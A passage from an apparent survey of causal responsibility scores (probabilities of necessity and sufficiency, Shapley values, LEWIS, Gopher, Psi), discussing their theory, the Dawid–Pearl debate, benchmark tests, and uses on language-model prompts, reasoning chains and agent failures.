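- The inputs used for the average include some outside the neighbourhood of interest. One such training example is enough.
- The class of possible models includes functions that have the chosen behaviour near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

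Suppose a user must decide from the attribution alone whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output. Specificity and sensitivity are the user's success rates in the two cases, each measured on the model where the user does worst. By the theorem, their sum cannot exceed 1, which is what a coin toss achieves.

This result concerns the worst case, so attributions could still be informative for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that on eight standard datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They checked whether attributions could be used to tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was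 close to guessing on images.

The theorems do not cover PN and PS because these scores are not complete. Under the original flip rate, the three neighbours produce the error with probability 0.972, so complete attributions for the three labels would add up to 0.028. But the labels' PNs add up to 0.55 and their PSs to 2.84.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and looking at the output, which is also how one computes these scores for a model that one can run. They prove that enough runs will detect whether a feature matters, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. In one example, about 20,000 runs detect a model's sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

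PN and PS partly share this problem, because any average over many cases can hide what happens in one. The loan purpose could have the same sufficiency score of 28 per cent in two lending models for rejected applicants like Maeve, even though one model would approve her furniture loan and the other would refuse it. Rerunning the model on her own form avoids this. According to Carloni and colleagues, Watson and colleagues found that Shapley values are built from a quantity that corresponds to a probability of sufficiency, as Watson's group defines it. Shapley values average the differences between such quantities, which loses the information about a particular change.

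Shapley values can also conflict with actual causation. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal group of features whose values guarantee that prediction. In a model with only inputs and an output, such a feature is part of an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can receive a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one receives zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

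Suppose a lender approves everyone except applicants who have debts and no guarantor, and that all four combinations are equally common. An applicant with debts and a guarantor gets the loan. The guarantor ensures this whether or not there are debts, so the debts are not part of any actual cause, and their PN is zero. Their Shapley value is −1/8, and the guarantor's is 3/8. The debts' value is negative because debts lead the model to reject applicants who have no guarantor, but that played no role in this decision.

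*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated. It proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features. This is consistent with the earlier examples of overdetermination, where the group was a cause but no member was a cause on its own.

### Causes of the output and causes in the world

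Carloni and colleagues describe a bank whose model decides on loans and a clinic whose model predicts diabetes. If changing the income field turns a refusal into an approval, income affects the bank's decision, because the model makes that decision. But if lowering the weight field reduces the predicted risk of diabetes, losing weight may not change the patient's actual risk. Critics who say that feature scores aren't causal are often thinking of cases like the clinic, while defenders are usually thinking of cases like the bank.

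The same disagreement lies behind a dispute over how to compute Shapley values. The calculation requires the model's expected output when only some features are known. One can draw the unknown features either from cases that share the known values, which is called conditioning, or from all cases, which is called intervening.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares conditioning with intervening, using a model with two features that are both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average, and this 1/2 is divided between the features. Conditioning gives each feature 1/4, because knowing the second reveals the first. Intervening gives the first feature 1/2 and the second 0.

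The developers of SHAP defined its values by conditioning, but their software approximated this by drawing the missing features independently. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the entries that the program receives. The entries cause the output regardless of how the attributes affect one another, so intervening on the entries requires no causal model of the world.

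Kumar and colleagues find serious faults in both versions. Conditioning requires a model of how every subset of features relates to the rest, and its results depend on which redundant features the dataset includes. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, the first feature would score 1/2 on its own, 1/4 if the dataset also included a copy that the model ignores, and 1/6 with two such copies. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different scores.

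Intervening avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a retired applicant aged 20. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate in realistic cases but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP uses, so the explanations make the models look fair. PN and PS have the same weakness whenever they rely on artificial inputs.

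Even with independent features, a Shapley value may give little information about the effect of changing a feature. If a model multiplies features that each average zero, every feature receives an equal share of the output, whatever its value.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposite side from Janzing and colleagues and intervenes on the real attributes, so setting one feature also changes the features it causes. In its example, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. Suppose each degree adds 10 rentals and the yearly average is 11 degrees. The prediction for a 13-degree day is then 20 rentals above average in any season. But if winter days average 4 degrees and autumn days 15, that day is unusually warm for winter and slightly cool for autumn.

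| Method | Winter: season / temperature | Autumn: season / temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the model's inputs | 0 / +20 | 0 / +20 |
| Intervene on the world, averaging over both orders | −35 / +55 | +20 / 0 |
| Intervene on the world, with season always first | −70 / +90 | +40 / −20 |

Heskes and colleagues find the first row counterintuitive because people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. Their method would assign the season no credit if season and temperature were related only through a common cause, whereas conditioning would still assign it some. They say the choice between the last two rows depends on the context.

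A developer tracing a wrong forecast to a faulty thermometer still needs the first row, since the season never enters the model.

The criticism that Shapley values only track correlation therefore applies much better to the conditional version than to the interventional one. Urbaniak and colleagues direct it at SHAP in general, and use it to explain why SHAP splits the responsibility for Alice's rejection roughly evenly between her gender and her credit. But the split does not require correlation. If gender and credit are independent and each of their values is equally common, conditioning and intervening give identical results, and both features still get the same Shapley value because the bank's policy treats them symmetrically. SHAP gets Alice's case wrong because it uses only inputs and outputs, not whether the bank checked her credit.

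### Dawid's doubts and the stated question

The most general objection predates all these methods. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, argued that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or test assumptions about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

Dawid distinguishes the effects of causes (will aspirin help my headache?) from the causes of effects (did my headache go away because I took aspirin?). He holds that the question about the future needs only a forecast, not counterfactuals, and *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) treats causal inference as an aid to decisions such as whether to take the aspirin. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), he accepted that the question about the past does seem to need counterfactuals, but he thinks people underestimate how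 hard it is to model. The probability of necessity (PN) answers the question about the past, whereas a developer who asks what deleting an example will do is asking about the future.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactual claims have testable content. Ohm's law gives the voltage across a resistor had the current been different, and nobody thinks the law untestable just because one cannot apply both currents at once. On his reading, to say that aspirin cured a person's headache is to predict that it will help the same person next time, which repeated trials can check if the person does not change in between. He also argued that untestable assumptions are harmless if they affect no decisions, and that if they do affect decisions, the results will test them.

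Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, found Dawid's framework compatible in many respects with causal graphs. Beckers sides with Dawid on one central point, arguing that even by Pearl's standards, adding unobserved variables does not always turn a probabilistic model into a meaningful deterministic one. But he proposes a different account of counterfactuals instead of giving them up. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, conclude that counterfactual answers are somewhat arbitrary, and that knowing more about the problem can reduce this arbitrariness but generally not eliminate it. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid still sees "too many ambiguities" in applying structural models to the causes of effects.

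Rerunning a deterministic classifier provides most of the further knowledge that Dawid and Musio have in mind, but it cannot determine which alternative an explanation should compare with the actual case.

Defenders can reply that a score can depend on a stated question without being arbitrary. A death rate depends on the population and the period, but once these are fixed, the rate is a matter of fact. In the same way, anyone who assumes independent flips at a rate of 0.1 will calculate a PS of 0.95 for the first neighbour's label. This defence works only if the analyst states the question in advance and has a reason for asking it. An analyst who can choose the flip rate after seeing the results can give that label any PN between 0 and 1.

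## Tests against planted faults and known causes

Experiments can show whether a score is useful even if people disagree about which question it should answer. In a recovery test, the experimenter deliberately damages some of the data and checks whether the high-scoring items are the damaged ones. In an agreement test, the experimenter builds a system with known equations, calculates the correct score from its definition and compares the estimated score with it. In a repair test, the experimenter acts on the scores, for example by relabelling the highest-scoring examples, then retrains the model and measures whether the error falls.

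A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the three-neighbour example, a label's probability of sufficiency (PS) of 0.95 exactly matches Pearl's definition, but correcting that label alone repairs nothing. A mislabelled example that affects no prediction is a fault but not a cause of any error, so a good causal score should be low for it. A developer can also reduce an error by changing correct labels, in which case the repair succeeds but no fault has been found.

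### Finding planted faults

Chakarov and colleagues tested whether Psi, their tool for ranking training labels by PS, could recover labels they had corrupted. They corrupted 10 per cent of the labels in each of four training sets, retrained the model, and collected the test cases it newly got wrong. They then used Psi to look for the labels responsible for these errors.

Two of the datasets were real, and the researchers corrupted their labels systematically. In 2,000 film reviews, they picked a word that appears in a tenth of the reviews and labeled every review containing it as negative. In 4,000 census records, they picked a demographic group that made up a tenth of the records and labeled everyone in it as a high earner. The other two datasets were simulated points with only two features, one with 1,000 points in cleanly separable clusters and one with 2,000 in a concentric arrangement.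 In these, the researchers flipped a random tenth of the labels. The table shows Psi's "accuracy" on each dataset.

| Dataset | Corruption | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Systematic | 58% | 100% |
| Census income | Systematic | 70% | 100% |
| Separable clusters | Random | 93% | 38% |
| Concentric classes | Random | 11% | 18% |

Chakarov and colleagues define accuracy in the caption to their results as the share of planted errors that Psi found, but in the text as the share of the labels returned by Psi that were wrong. If 200 labels are wrong and Psi returns 20, all of them wrong, its accuracy is 10 per cent by the caption's definition and 100 per cent by the text's. The authors probably used the text's definition, because they say that random picking would score 10 per cent. A randomly picked label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong however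 many are picked, whereas the share of planted errors found grows with the number of picks. In the text they also give 34 per cent, not 38, for trees on the clusters.

Random picking may do even worse than that on the real datasets, because some reviews containing the chosen word must have been negative already. If half of them were, the marking changed only 5 per cent of the labels, and Psi's 58 per cent is a bigger improvement over random picking than it appears.

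A bigger problem is that random picking is the only baseline. Psi's developers argued for PS because flipping single labels fails when several errors act together, but they did not report how well single flips do on these datasets. They also did not try sorting the labels by loss, which takes almost no extra computation and did about as well as the best influence methods in Brophy and colleagues' tests. Comparing PS with sorting by loss would have been especially informative on the film reviews and census records, because sorting by loss should do worst when corruption is systematic.

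These 2016 results come from small models. Newer studies of label errors, such as Li and colleagues' tests of how the choice of behaviour affects influence scores, use larger networks but do not cover PS. It is therefore unclear how Psi would compare with current methods.

Psi's poor result on the concentric classes is partly to be expected of a causal score. Logistic regression had an error rate of 47 per cent there before any corruption, hardly better than chance, and the corruption raised it only to 49 per cent. The planted errors therefore caused few new mistakes that Psi could trace back to them. That would justify missing planted errors, but not returning labels of which only 11 per cent were wrong, about the same as random picking achieves.

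Combining several mistakes made the search for wrong labels more accurate. With logistic regression on the film reviews, adding 18 other misclassified test cases to the one under investigation raised the share of returned labels that were wrong from 45 to 54 per cent.

Pradhan and colleagues, who developed Gopher to trace a model's bias to groups of training records, also ran a small recovery test. They added poisoned records designed to resemble ordinary ones, and a standard outlier detector caught none of them. They then clustered the training data and ranked the clusters by estimated influence. The top two clusters contained almost 70 per cent of the poisoned records. But Pradhan and colleagues don't report the size of those clusters, and the result would mean little if they also held most of the clean data. The test also used clusters instead of the readable rules Gopher produces.

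Gopher's census data offer a better test of its rules because they have a known fault. Married people's entries give household income, and the data contain more married men than married women, so being male appears to go with a high income. Pradhan and colleagues found that deleting all married people, about 47 per cent of the records, nearly removes the gender gap. Yet the rule that selects all married people was not among Gopher's top three for a neural network trained on these data.

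Their explanation is that the rule scores low on bias removed per share of data deleted. But if deleting 47 per cent of the data removes nearly all the bias, the rule's score is about 2, which is higher than the 1.76 that the best of the three chosen rules scores after retraining. The likelier explanation is that Gopher ranks rules by their estimated effects, and its estimates were far too low for this network.

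### Repairing the model

Chakarov and colleagues also flipped the labels that Psi flagged, without inspecting them, and retrained the model. The table shows the error rate on separate validation data at each stage.

| Dataset and model | Before corruption | After corruption | After Psi's flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, logistic regression | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Film reviews, trees | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
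| Census income, logistic regression | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Census income, trees | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Separable clusters, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Separable clusters, trees | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Concentric classes, logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Concentric classes, trees | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the corruption was systematic, the flips undid between a third and five sixths of the damage. Random corruption did so little damage that there was hardly anything to repair.

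For trees, flipping the labels that Psi returned reduced the error on the film reviews only to 0.21. If Psi had found every planted error and nothing else, flipping those labels would have restored the original data, and the error should have returned to 0.18. The text suggests that the accuracy of 100 per cent means every label Psi returned was a planted error. If so, the remaining damage came from planted errors that Psi missed.

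Flipping the labels returned for the film reviews with logistic regression reduced the validation error by 5 percentage points, even though 42 per cent of those labels had been correct by the text's definition, and flipping the correct ones introduced new errors. A developer who only wants a better model may accept the new errors, but one who wants a clean dataset would have to inspect each label.

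The user also has to decide when to stop flipping labels. As Chakarov and colleagues worked down the ranking, the validation error fell to a minimum and then rose again. They suggest plotting this curve to choose a cut-off, which requires validation cases with trustworthy labels. If they chose their own cut-offs this way, their error rates after repair are slightly too low, because they used the same data to choose the cut-off and to measure the result.

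Pradhan and colleagues mainly tested Gopher on repairing a model's bias, measured as the gap between two groups of people in their rate of favourable predictions. They studied age bias with 1,000 German credit records, gender bias with 48,000 census records and racial bias with 72,548 records of people stopped by the New York police. They deleted each set of training records that Gopher identified, retrained the model and measured how much of the gap disappeared.

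The baseline rules are the branches of a decision tree trained to predict each record's influence. For each rule, the table gives the share of the data it covers, then the share of the bias that disappeared.

| Data and model | Gopher's top three rules | Baseline's rules |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | 5.0% / 55.2%; 6.3% / 35.8%; 5.1% / 14.8% | 6.1% / 32.3%; 5.6% / 33.1%; 12.9% / 8.0% |
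| Census income, neural network | 7.9% / 12.0%; 6.3% / 11.0%; 7.4% / 6.0% | 10.9% / 9.8%; 13.2% / 10.8%; 5.9% / 11.0% |
| Police stops, logistic regression | 16.9% / 25.6%; 13.0% / 13.7%; 7.0% / 8.2% | 13.2% / 27.0% for the top rule |

Deleting the records of women aged 45 or over, a twentieth of the credit records, removed more than half of the age bias. The baseline's rules depended on which software library was used to fit the model. The table shows its rules for the scikit-learn version, but for the PyTorch version its top two rules were consistent with Gopher's.

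Gopher's advantage is less clear on the other datasets. On the census records, the baseline's third rule removed more bias per record deleted than any of Gopher's three. On the police stops, the baseline's top rule removed slightly more bias than Gopher's while deleting less data. Gopher's rules were more consistent on this dataset, since one of the baseline's other rules removed only 0.15 per cent of the bias.

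These repairs may also look better than they are. Gopher searches for groups whose removal reduces the bias on the test data. Pradhan and colleagues split each dataset only into training and test data, so they measured the improvement on the same cases that had guided the search. The credit dataset has only 1,000 records, so some of the improvement could be specific to those cases. Gopher also ranks groups without regard to the model's accuracy. Its developers point out that deleting all the training data would give a perfectly unbiased model that guesses at random, and Gopher favours small groups partly to limit the loss of accuracy.

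Reducing bias by deleting records does not show that the records were wrong. When Pradhan and colleagues inspected the top two groups in the credit data, they found older people whom the dataset mostly labels as low credit risks. Deleting them weakened the link between age and credit risk in the training data, which would reduce the bias whether the labels were mistaken or these people repaid their loans.

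Updating a group's records removed less bias than deleting them in six of nine cases. Changing the records of the women aged 45 or over to describe men under 45 removed 42.0 per cent of the bias, compared with 55.2 per cent for deletion. In one census group of women who had never married, deletion removed 19.1 per cent of the bias, but changing the records to describe married men removed only 0.6 per cent. The largest gain over deletion came from a group of white people whom the police had stopped for apparently studying a potential victim. Changing their recorded behaviour and distance from the crime scene removed 13.7 per cent of the bias, compared with 8.2 per cent for deletion. All these updates make the records less accurate, so they reduce the model's measured bias without correcting a fault in the data.

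LEWIS scores input features and recommends changes to them. The LEWIS paper tested these recommendations on 1,000 simulated people with unfavourable outcomes, requiring a sufficiency score of at least 0.9. Under the true equations, every recommendation met this requirement at the lowest possible cost. This is good evidence that the search works when the causal assumptions are right, but it does not test whether the changes correct model errors. If the model was right to reject an applicant whose savings were too low, saving more makes the applicant creditworthy without correcting any mistake.

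### Matching a known score

LEWIS's developers tested it on simulated data because real loan records don't include correct necessity and sufficiency scores. They generated 10,000 loan applicants from a causal diagram based on the German credit data and trained a random forest to predict credit scores. Since they knew the equations that generated the data, they could calculate the true necessity and sufficiency scores by Pearl's three steps. LEWIS's estimates were consistently close to the true scores, and they varied less as the sample grew.

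SHAP gave age and sex scores close to zero, and so did permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values raises a model's error. Age and sex affected the outcome only through other attributes, such as the status of the applicant's bank account. LEWIS's developers count the near-zero scores as a failure, although they are correct for someone debugging the forest itself. The test shows that LEWIS can estimate the scores it defines when it has the right causal diagram, but not that those scores suit the user's purpose.

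The developers also tested what happens when a better value sometimes makes the outcome worse, which violates the monotonicity assumption behind LEWIS's formulas. They measured the violation as the share of people with the worse value and a favourable outcome who would lose that outcome with the better value. When this share was below 0.25, LEWIS's scores differed from the true ones by less than 5 per cent and the ranking of the features did not change.

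This tolerance does not hold for every dataset. Let x′ be the worse value, o a favourable outcome and o′ an unfavourable one. It follows from LEWIS's formula that

estimated sufficiency = true sufficiency − violation × P(o | x′) / P(o′ | x′)

A violation of 0.25 lowers the estimate by 0.25 if half the people with the worse value have a favourable outcome, but by only 0.03 if a tenth do. Blurring the photographs corrected 40 of the 100 errors on sharp images, a violation of 0.4, but assuming monotonicity lowered the PS by only 0.04 because errors on sharp images were rare.

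On real datasets, LEWIS's developers could only check whether its scores fit earlier research and common sense. For example, LEWIS ranked the number of prior offences highest for software that predicts reoffending, as earlier studies had. Such checks may not separate good methods from bad ones, since LEWIS, SHAP and permutation importance produced similar rankings on a dataset about drug use.

Urbaniak and colleagues built a harder agreement test for Probabilistic Causal Impact, their score for what caused an outcome in a single case. They simulated an outcome that is the sum of three parts:

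- two inputs that always count, one with twice the weight of the other;
- the larger of two further inputs;
- an input that counts only while a gate is open.

One input has no effect, and its score serves as the zero point. The test uses one case in which the gate on another input is closed and one in which it is open, and lists what a good score should show in each. For instance, the gated input should not count while the gate is closed. The score passed all ten checks.

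However, they had considered twelve checks, and they report the two failures separately. Both concern the gated input, which represents preemption in this model. Its necessity score was 0.112 with the gate closed and 0.250 with it open. The pass mark, which they derived from the sampling noise, was 0.151, so the input counted as irrelevant with the gate closed and relevant with it open. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.081 to 0.365, so the test does not establish that opening the gate raised the score. With the gate open, the gated input should also have scored about the same as an ungated input of equal weight, but it scored 0.267 lower.

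The pass rule was also lenient, since it required only the central estimate to fall on the right side of the threshold. In three of the ten checks that passed, the confidence interval extends to the wrong side. The other results are more secure. In both cases, the input with the largest weight had the highest necessity score by a wide margin.

### Many bottles at once

Another benchmark by Urbaniak and colleagues gives better evidence on preemption. Each problem extends the story of Suzy and Billy, in which Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's can, to several bottles, each with its own pair of throwers. The outcome is that every bottle shatters, and the program has to name the child responsible for each one. Each bottle adds four variables, two for the throws and two for the possible hits, and the outcome adds one more.

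The exact method tries every group of throws with every group of witnesses (variables held at their actual values). This means 9 combinations for one bottle and 65,025 for four bottles, or 17 variables, at which point the search reached its 60-minute limit. Probabilistic Causal Impact samples combinations instead, and could run with up to 73 to 145 variables, depending on the number of samples. In the detailed results, the versions with witnesses identified the right child more than 85 per cent of the time for problems of up to 73 to 89 variables, but the same paper's overview puts that limit at about 60.

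A success rate of 85 per cent is only slightly higher than a simple rule can achieve without a theory of causation. If each child throws with probability one half, only one child threw in two thirds of the cases where the bottle shattered, and both threw in the rest. Naming whoever threw, and guessing when both did, would be right 83 per cent of the time. In a comparison with equal numbers of samples, the program averaged 94.1 per cent with witnesses and 86.1 per cent without them. The gain from witnesses is therefore better evidence for the method than the 85 per cent success rate.

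The problem is also unusually easy to sample. The bottles don't affect one another, exactly one child is responsible for each, and holding extra witnesses fixed never hides a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that these properties help their method. An exact method designed to use them would benefit too. It could treat each bottle separately, which would take 9 combinations per bottle, or 198 for the 22 bottles in the 89-variable problem. The program also only has to choose the higher of two scores, whereas someone explaining a model's error may have to decide whether a feature was a cause at all.

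For continuous outcomes, Urbaniak and colleagues had no established verdicts to compare with, so they stated in advance what they thought a good method should find. They simulated an epidemic in a population of 100 with a lockdown and a mask mandate, then tried to explain why many people were infected after the peak. The probability of more than 24 late infections was 0.84 under the lockdown alone and 0.81 under the masks alone, so simple comparisons could not separate the two policies. They expected the lockdown to be more responsible because masks add little once a lockdown is in force. The lockdown scored 0.965 and the masks 0.491, and the lockdown also scored higher in 18 of 20 further simulations. These results match the developers' own reading of the model, which is weaker evidence than a match with an independent answer.

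### House prices without a known answer

Urbaniak and colleagues also applied Probabilistic Causal Impact to a model that a company uses to value homes nationwide. The company trained it on millions of data points, and parts of it are deep neural networks. The researchers drew its causal diagram by hand with subject experts, then added links where the data contradicted the diagram. Even a simplified version for New York State has 25 variables and 99 links, too many for an exhaustive search for actual causes.

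The scores stabilized after about 25,000 samples, which took around an hour for 50 homes on ordinary hardware, so the method can run on a large commercial model. SHAP gave most of the responsibility to a few variables that many others influence, while Probabilistic Causal Impact spread it more evenly over earlier causes. Nobody knows the correct division, and Urbaniak and colleagues say that this case alone does not confirm that their scores are right. A confidentiality agreement prevents them from naming the variables, so readers cannot judge whether either result is plausible.

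The scores explain the price of a home, not why a valuation was wrong. To test them on errors without knowing the true causes of house prices, the company could falsify the floor area of some homes, run the model on the altered records, and check whether floor area receives a high score for the resulting valuation errors.

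## Responsibility scores for language models and agents

A language model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, because it draws its words at random. Its prompt may contain a long document, and any sentence in it could cause an error. When the model works as an agent, choosing actions and calling tools over many steps, an early mistake may have no visible effect until the end.

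### Sampling answers with and without a piece of the prompt

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and adds that it is probably Sydney. Over many runs, the chatbot answers "Sydney" 90 per cent of the time with this suggestion in the prompt and 30 per cent of the time without it. The model and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so the runs differ only in the suggestion and their random draws.

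Watson and Beckers give formulas for truly random mechanisms, which apply here because the prompt is the model's entire input, leaving no hidden variables. Under these formulas, the suggestion's probability of necessity (PN) for the wrong answer is 0.70, the share of runs without the suggestion that avoid the error. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.90, the share of runs with the suggestion that produce the error. An analyst who instead treats the random seed as a fixed background factor gets a PN between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on how the seed links the run with the suggestion to the run without it.

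An estimate from a few runs can be far from the true PN of 0.70. The table shows what four runs without the suggestion would produce.

| Runs that still answer "Sydney" | Estimated PN | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 |

Almost a quarter of the time, the analyst would conclude that the error could not have happened without the suggestion. With 100 runs, the estimate would usually fall between 0.61 and 0.79.

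### Models that report what influenced them

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use four such runs to decide whether a piece of information influenced an answer. If the model's answer disagrees with the information, they count the information as non-influential. If it agrees, they check how many of the four answers generated without the information also agree. They count the information as influential if at most one does and non-influential if at least three do, and they leave the case unscored if exactly two do. "Influential" therefore means an estimated PN of at least 0.75.

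When the chatbot answers "Sydney", this rule would label the suggestion influential 65 per cent of the time and non-influential 8 per cent of the time. Such borderline cases seem rare in practice. When Zhou and colleagues simulated four new runs for each case, 97 to 98 per cent of the labels stayed the same.

They then tested whether models can report these influences themselves. Each answer had to end with a line naming any supplied information that it depended on. They scored these lines by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential information. Guessing would score 0.50. Eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 named the suggestion in 10 per cent of the cases where it was influential. GPT-5 mini named it in 71 per cent of those cases, but also in 65 per cent of the cases where it was not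 influential.

The CREDIT training method takes a model's own answers, rewrites only the last line to match the label from the reruns, and fine-tunes the model on the result. This raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to report the influence in its reasoning worked less well: the reasoning scored 0.74, but the final line, which is what the user reads, stayed at 0.50. A model trained only on examples of user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing.

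These reports add little to what the user can already see when the model makes an error. A simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scored 0.94 to 0.99 on wrong suggestions, compared with 0.85 to 0.99 for three of the trained models. The rule does well because a model seldom gives the suggested wrong answer without the suggestion. The reports are more useful when the suggestion is correct, because a match alone doesn't show whether the model would have given the same answer anyway.

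Rerunning the model is also more accurate than using its self-report. According to Zhou and colleagues, one extra run without the suggestion recovers their four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. They call this figure optimistic because the extra run is one of the four that determined the label. They defend self-reports mainly because self-reports cost less than reruns, and because a user who receives a single answer may be unable to rerun the model.

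The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of items. If a prompt contains 20 retrieved passages, removing each in turn and generating four answers each time takes 80 runs. Removing every pair takes another 760, and testing every possible group takes about 4.2 million. The analyst must also be able to remove an item without changing the task, which is easy for a user's suggestion but hard for a tool result that later steps build on.

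Testing items one at a time also misses overdetermination, so two passages that give the same false date would both count as non-influential. CREDIT would learn this mistake from its labels, so even a perfectly trained model would report that it relied on neither passage. The tests by Zhou and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, because the items in their multi-item prompts supported different answers.

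### Necessary and sufficient reasoning steps

PN and PS can also test whether a model reasons correctly about hypothetical cases. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) uses the rule that a number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. The cause is divisibility by 3, the outcome is divisibility by 6, and the cases are the numbers from 1 to 400. All 66 numbers divisible by 6 would lose that property if they were not divisible by 3, so PN is 1. Of the 267 numbers not divisible by 3, 134 are even and would become divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3, so PS is 0.50.

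González and Nori put such hypotheticals to three language models and calculated PN and PS from the replies. GPT-4's replies gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. GPT-3.5 answered almost all direct questions about divisibility correctly but got more than a quarter of the hypothetical ones wrong. On two other problems, no model's replies matched the true values of both PN and PS. All three models are long out of date, so the method is more interesting than the results.

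A few wrong replies can drastically change the method's estimate of PN. When González and Nori reversed 5 per cent of the correct hypothetical answers at random, the estimate fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. Reversing 20 per cent made it negative, which is impossible for a probability. They take this sensitivity as a reason to measure PN as well as error rates, but much of it comes from their formula, (P(y) − E₀)/P(x, y), where E₀ is the outcome rate without the cause. Only 66 of the 400 numbers (16.5 per cent) are divisible by 6, but the errors can affect all 400. An error rate of 5 per cent raises E₀ from 0 to 0.05 and lowers the estimate to (0.165 − 0.05)/0.165 = 0.70, and an error rate of 20 per cent gives −0.21. Counting only the replies for the 66 numbers divisible by 6 would give about 0.95 with 5 per cent errors and 0.80 with 20 per cent.

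Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score the steps that a model writes out before its answer. Their procedure removes steps that the answer does not need:

1. Generate a chain of steps and continue only if it leads to the correct answer.
2. Replace one step with an alternative and let a model write the rest of the chain, several times over.
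3. Have a model rate each new chain. The step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 1 minus the average rating.
4. Drop the step if its PNS is below a threshold, and move on to the next.

The original chain always gives the right answer, so PNS reduces to the chance that the altered chain fails. The rating covers coherence as well as the final answer, so the score is only roughly a probability of error. Models also tend to repeat steps, and a repeated step would look unnecessary each time it appears. Yu and colleagues therefore require the new steps to differ in meaning from the ones they replace.

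On a set of school mathematics problems, this procedure cut one model's chains from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90 to 97 per cent. The procedure has access to the correct answers, so this rise is weak evidence about accuracy on new problems. A better test is whether models learn from the shortened chains. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 1,229 chains, once using the full chains and once using the pruned ones. The table shows accuracy and the average number of steps on MATH-500, a harder set of problems.

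| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full chains | Pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4% / 77 | 81.6% / 55 | 78.2% / 33 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 84.6% / 77 | 82.8% / 52 | 91.7% / 36 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8% / 62 | 59.8% / 66 | 86.7% / 29 |

The pruned chains halved the length of the reasoning without lowering accuracy, although the first model learned more from the full chains. The test did not compare the pruned chains with chains shortened in some other way, so the benefit may come from brevity rather than from the causal score.

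Yu and colleagues score steps by how much they contribute to correct answers. To explain a wrong answer, one could treat the error as the outcome, replace a given step, and measure how often the model then avoids the error. Researchers who study agents ask much the same question about actions.

### The decisive error in an agent's run

An agent can produce a wrong result many steps after the decision that led to it (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026), whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure.

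Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error by a counterfactual. A mistaken action in a failed run is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, keeping everything before it the same and adjusting the later actions so that they are correct too. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

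Adjusting later actions makes a large difference. Suppose one agent opens last year's train timetable at step 2, and another reads the wrong column at step 6. Either mistake alone would make the answer wrong, so neither passes the but-for test. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, correcting step 2 also corrects step 6, so step 2 is decisive. The definition therefore favours the first serious mistake, even if the same agents would have gone on to fail anyway.

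The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and named the responsible agent and step, which took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion. The experts did not rerun the systems with the step corrected, so their labels are predictions of what a rerun would show.

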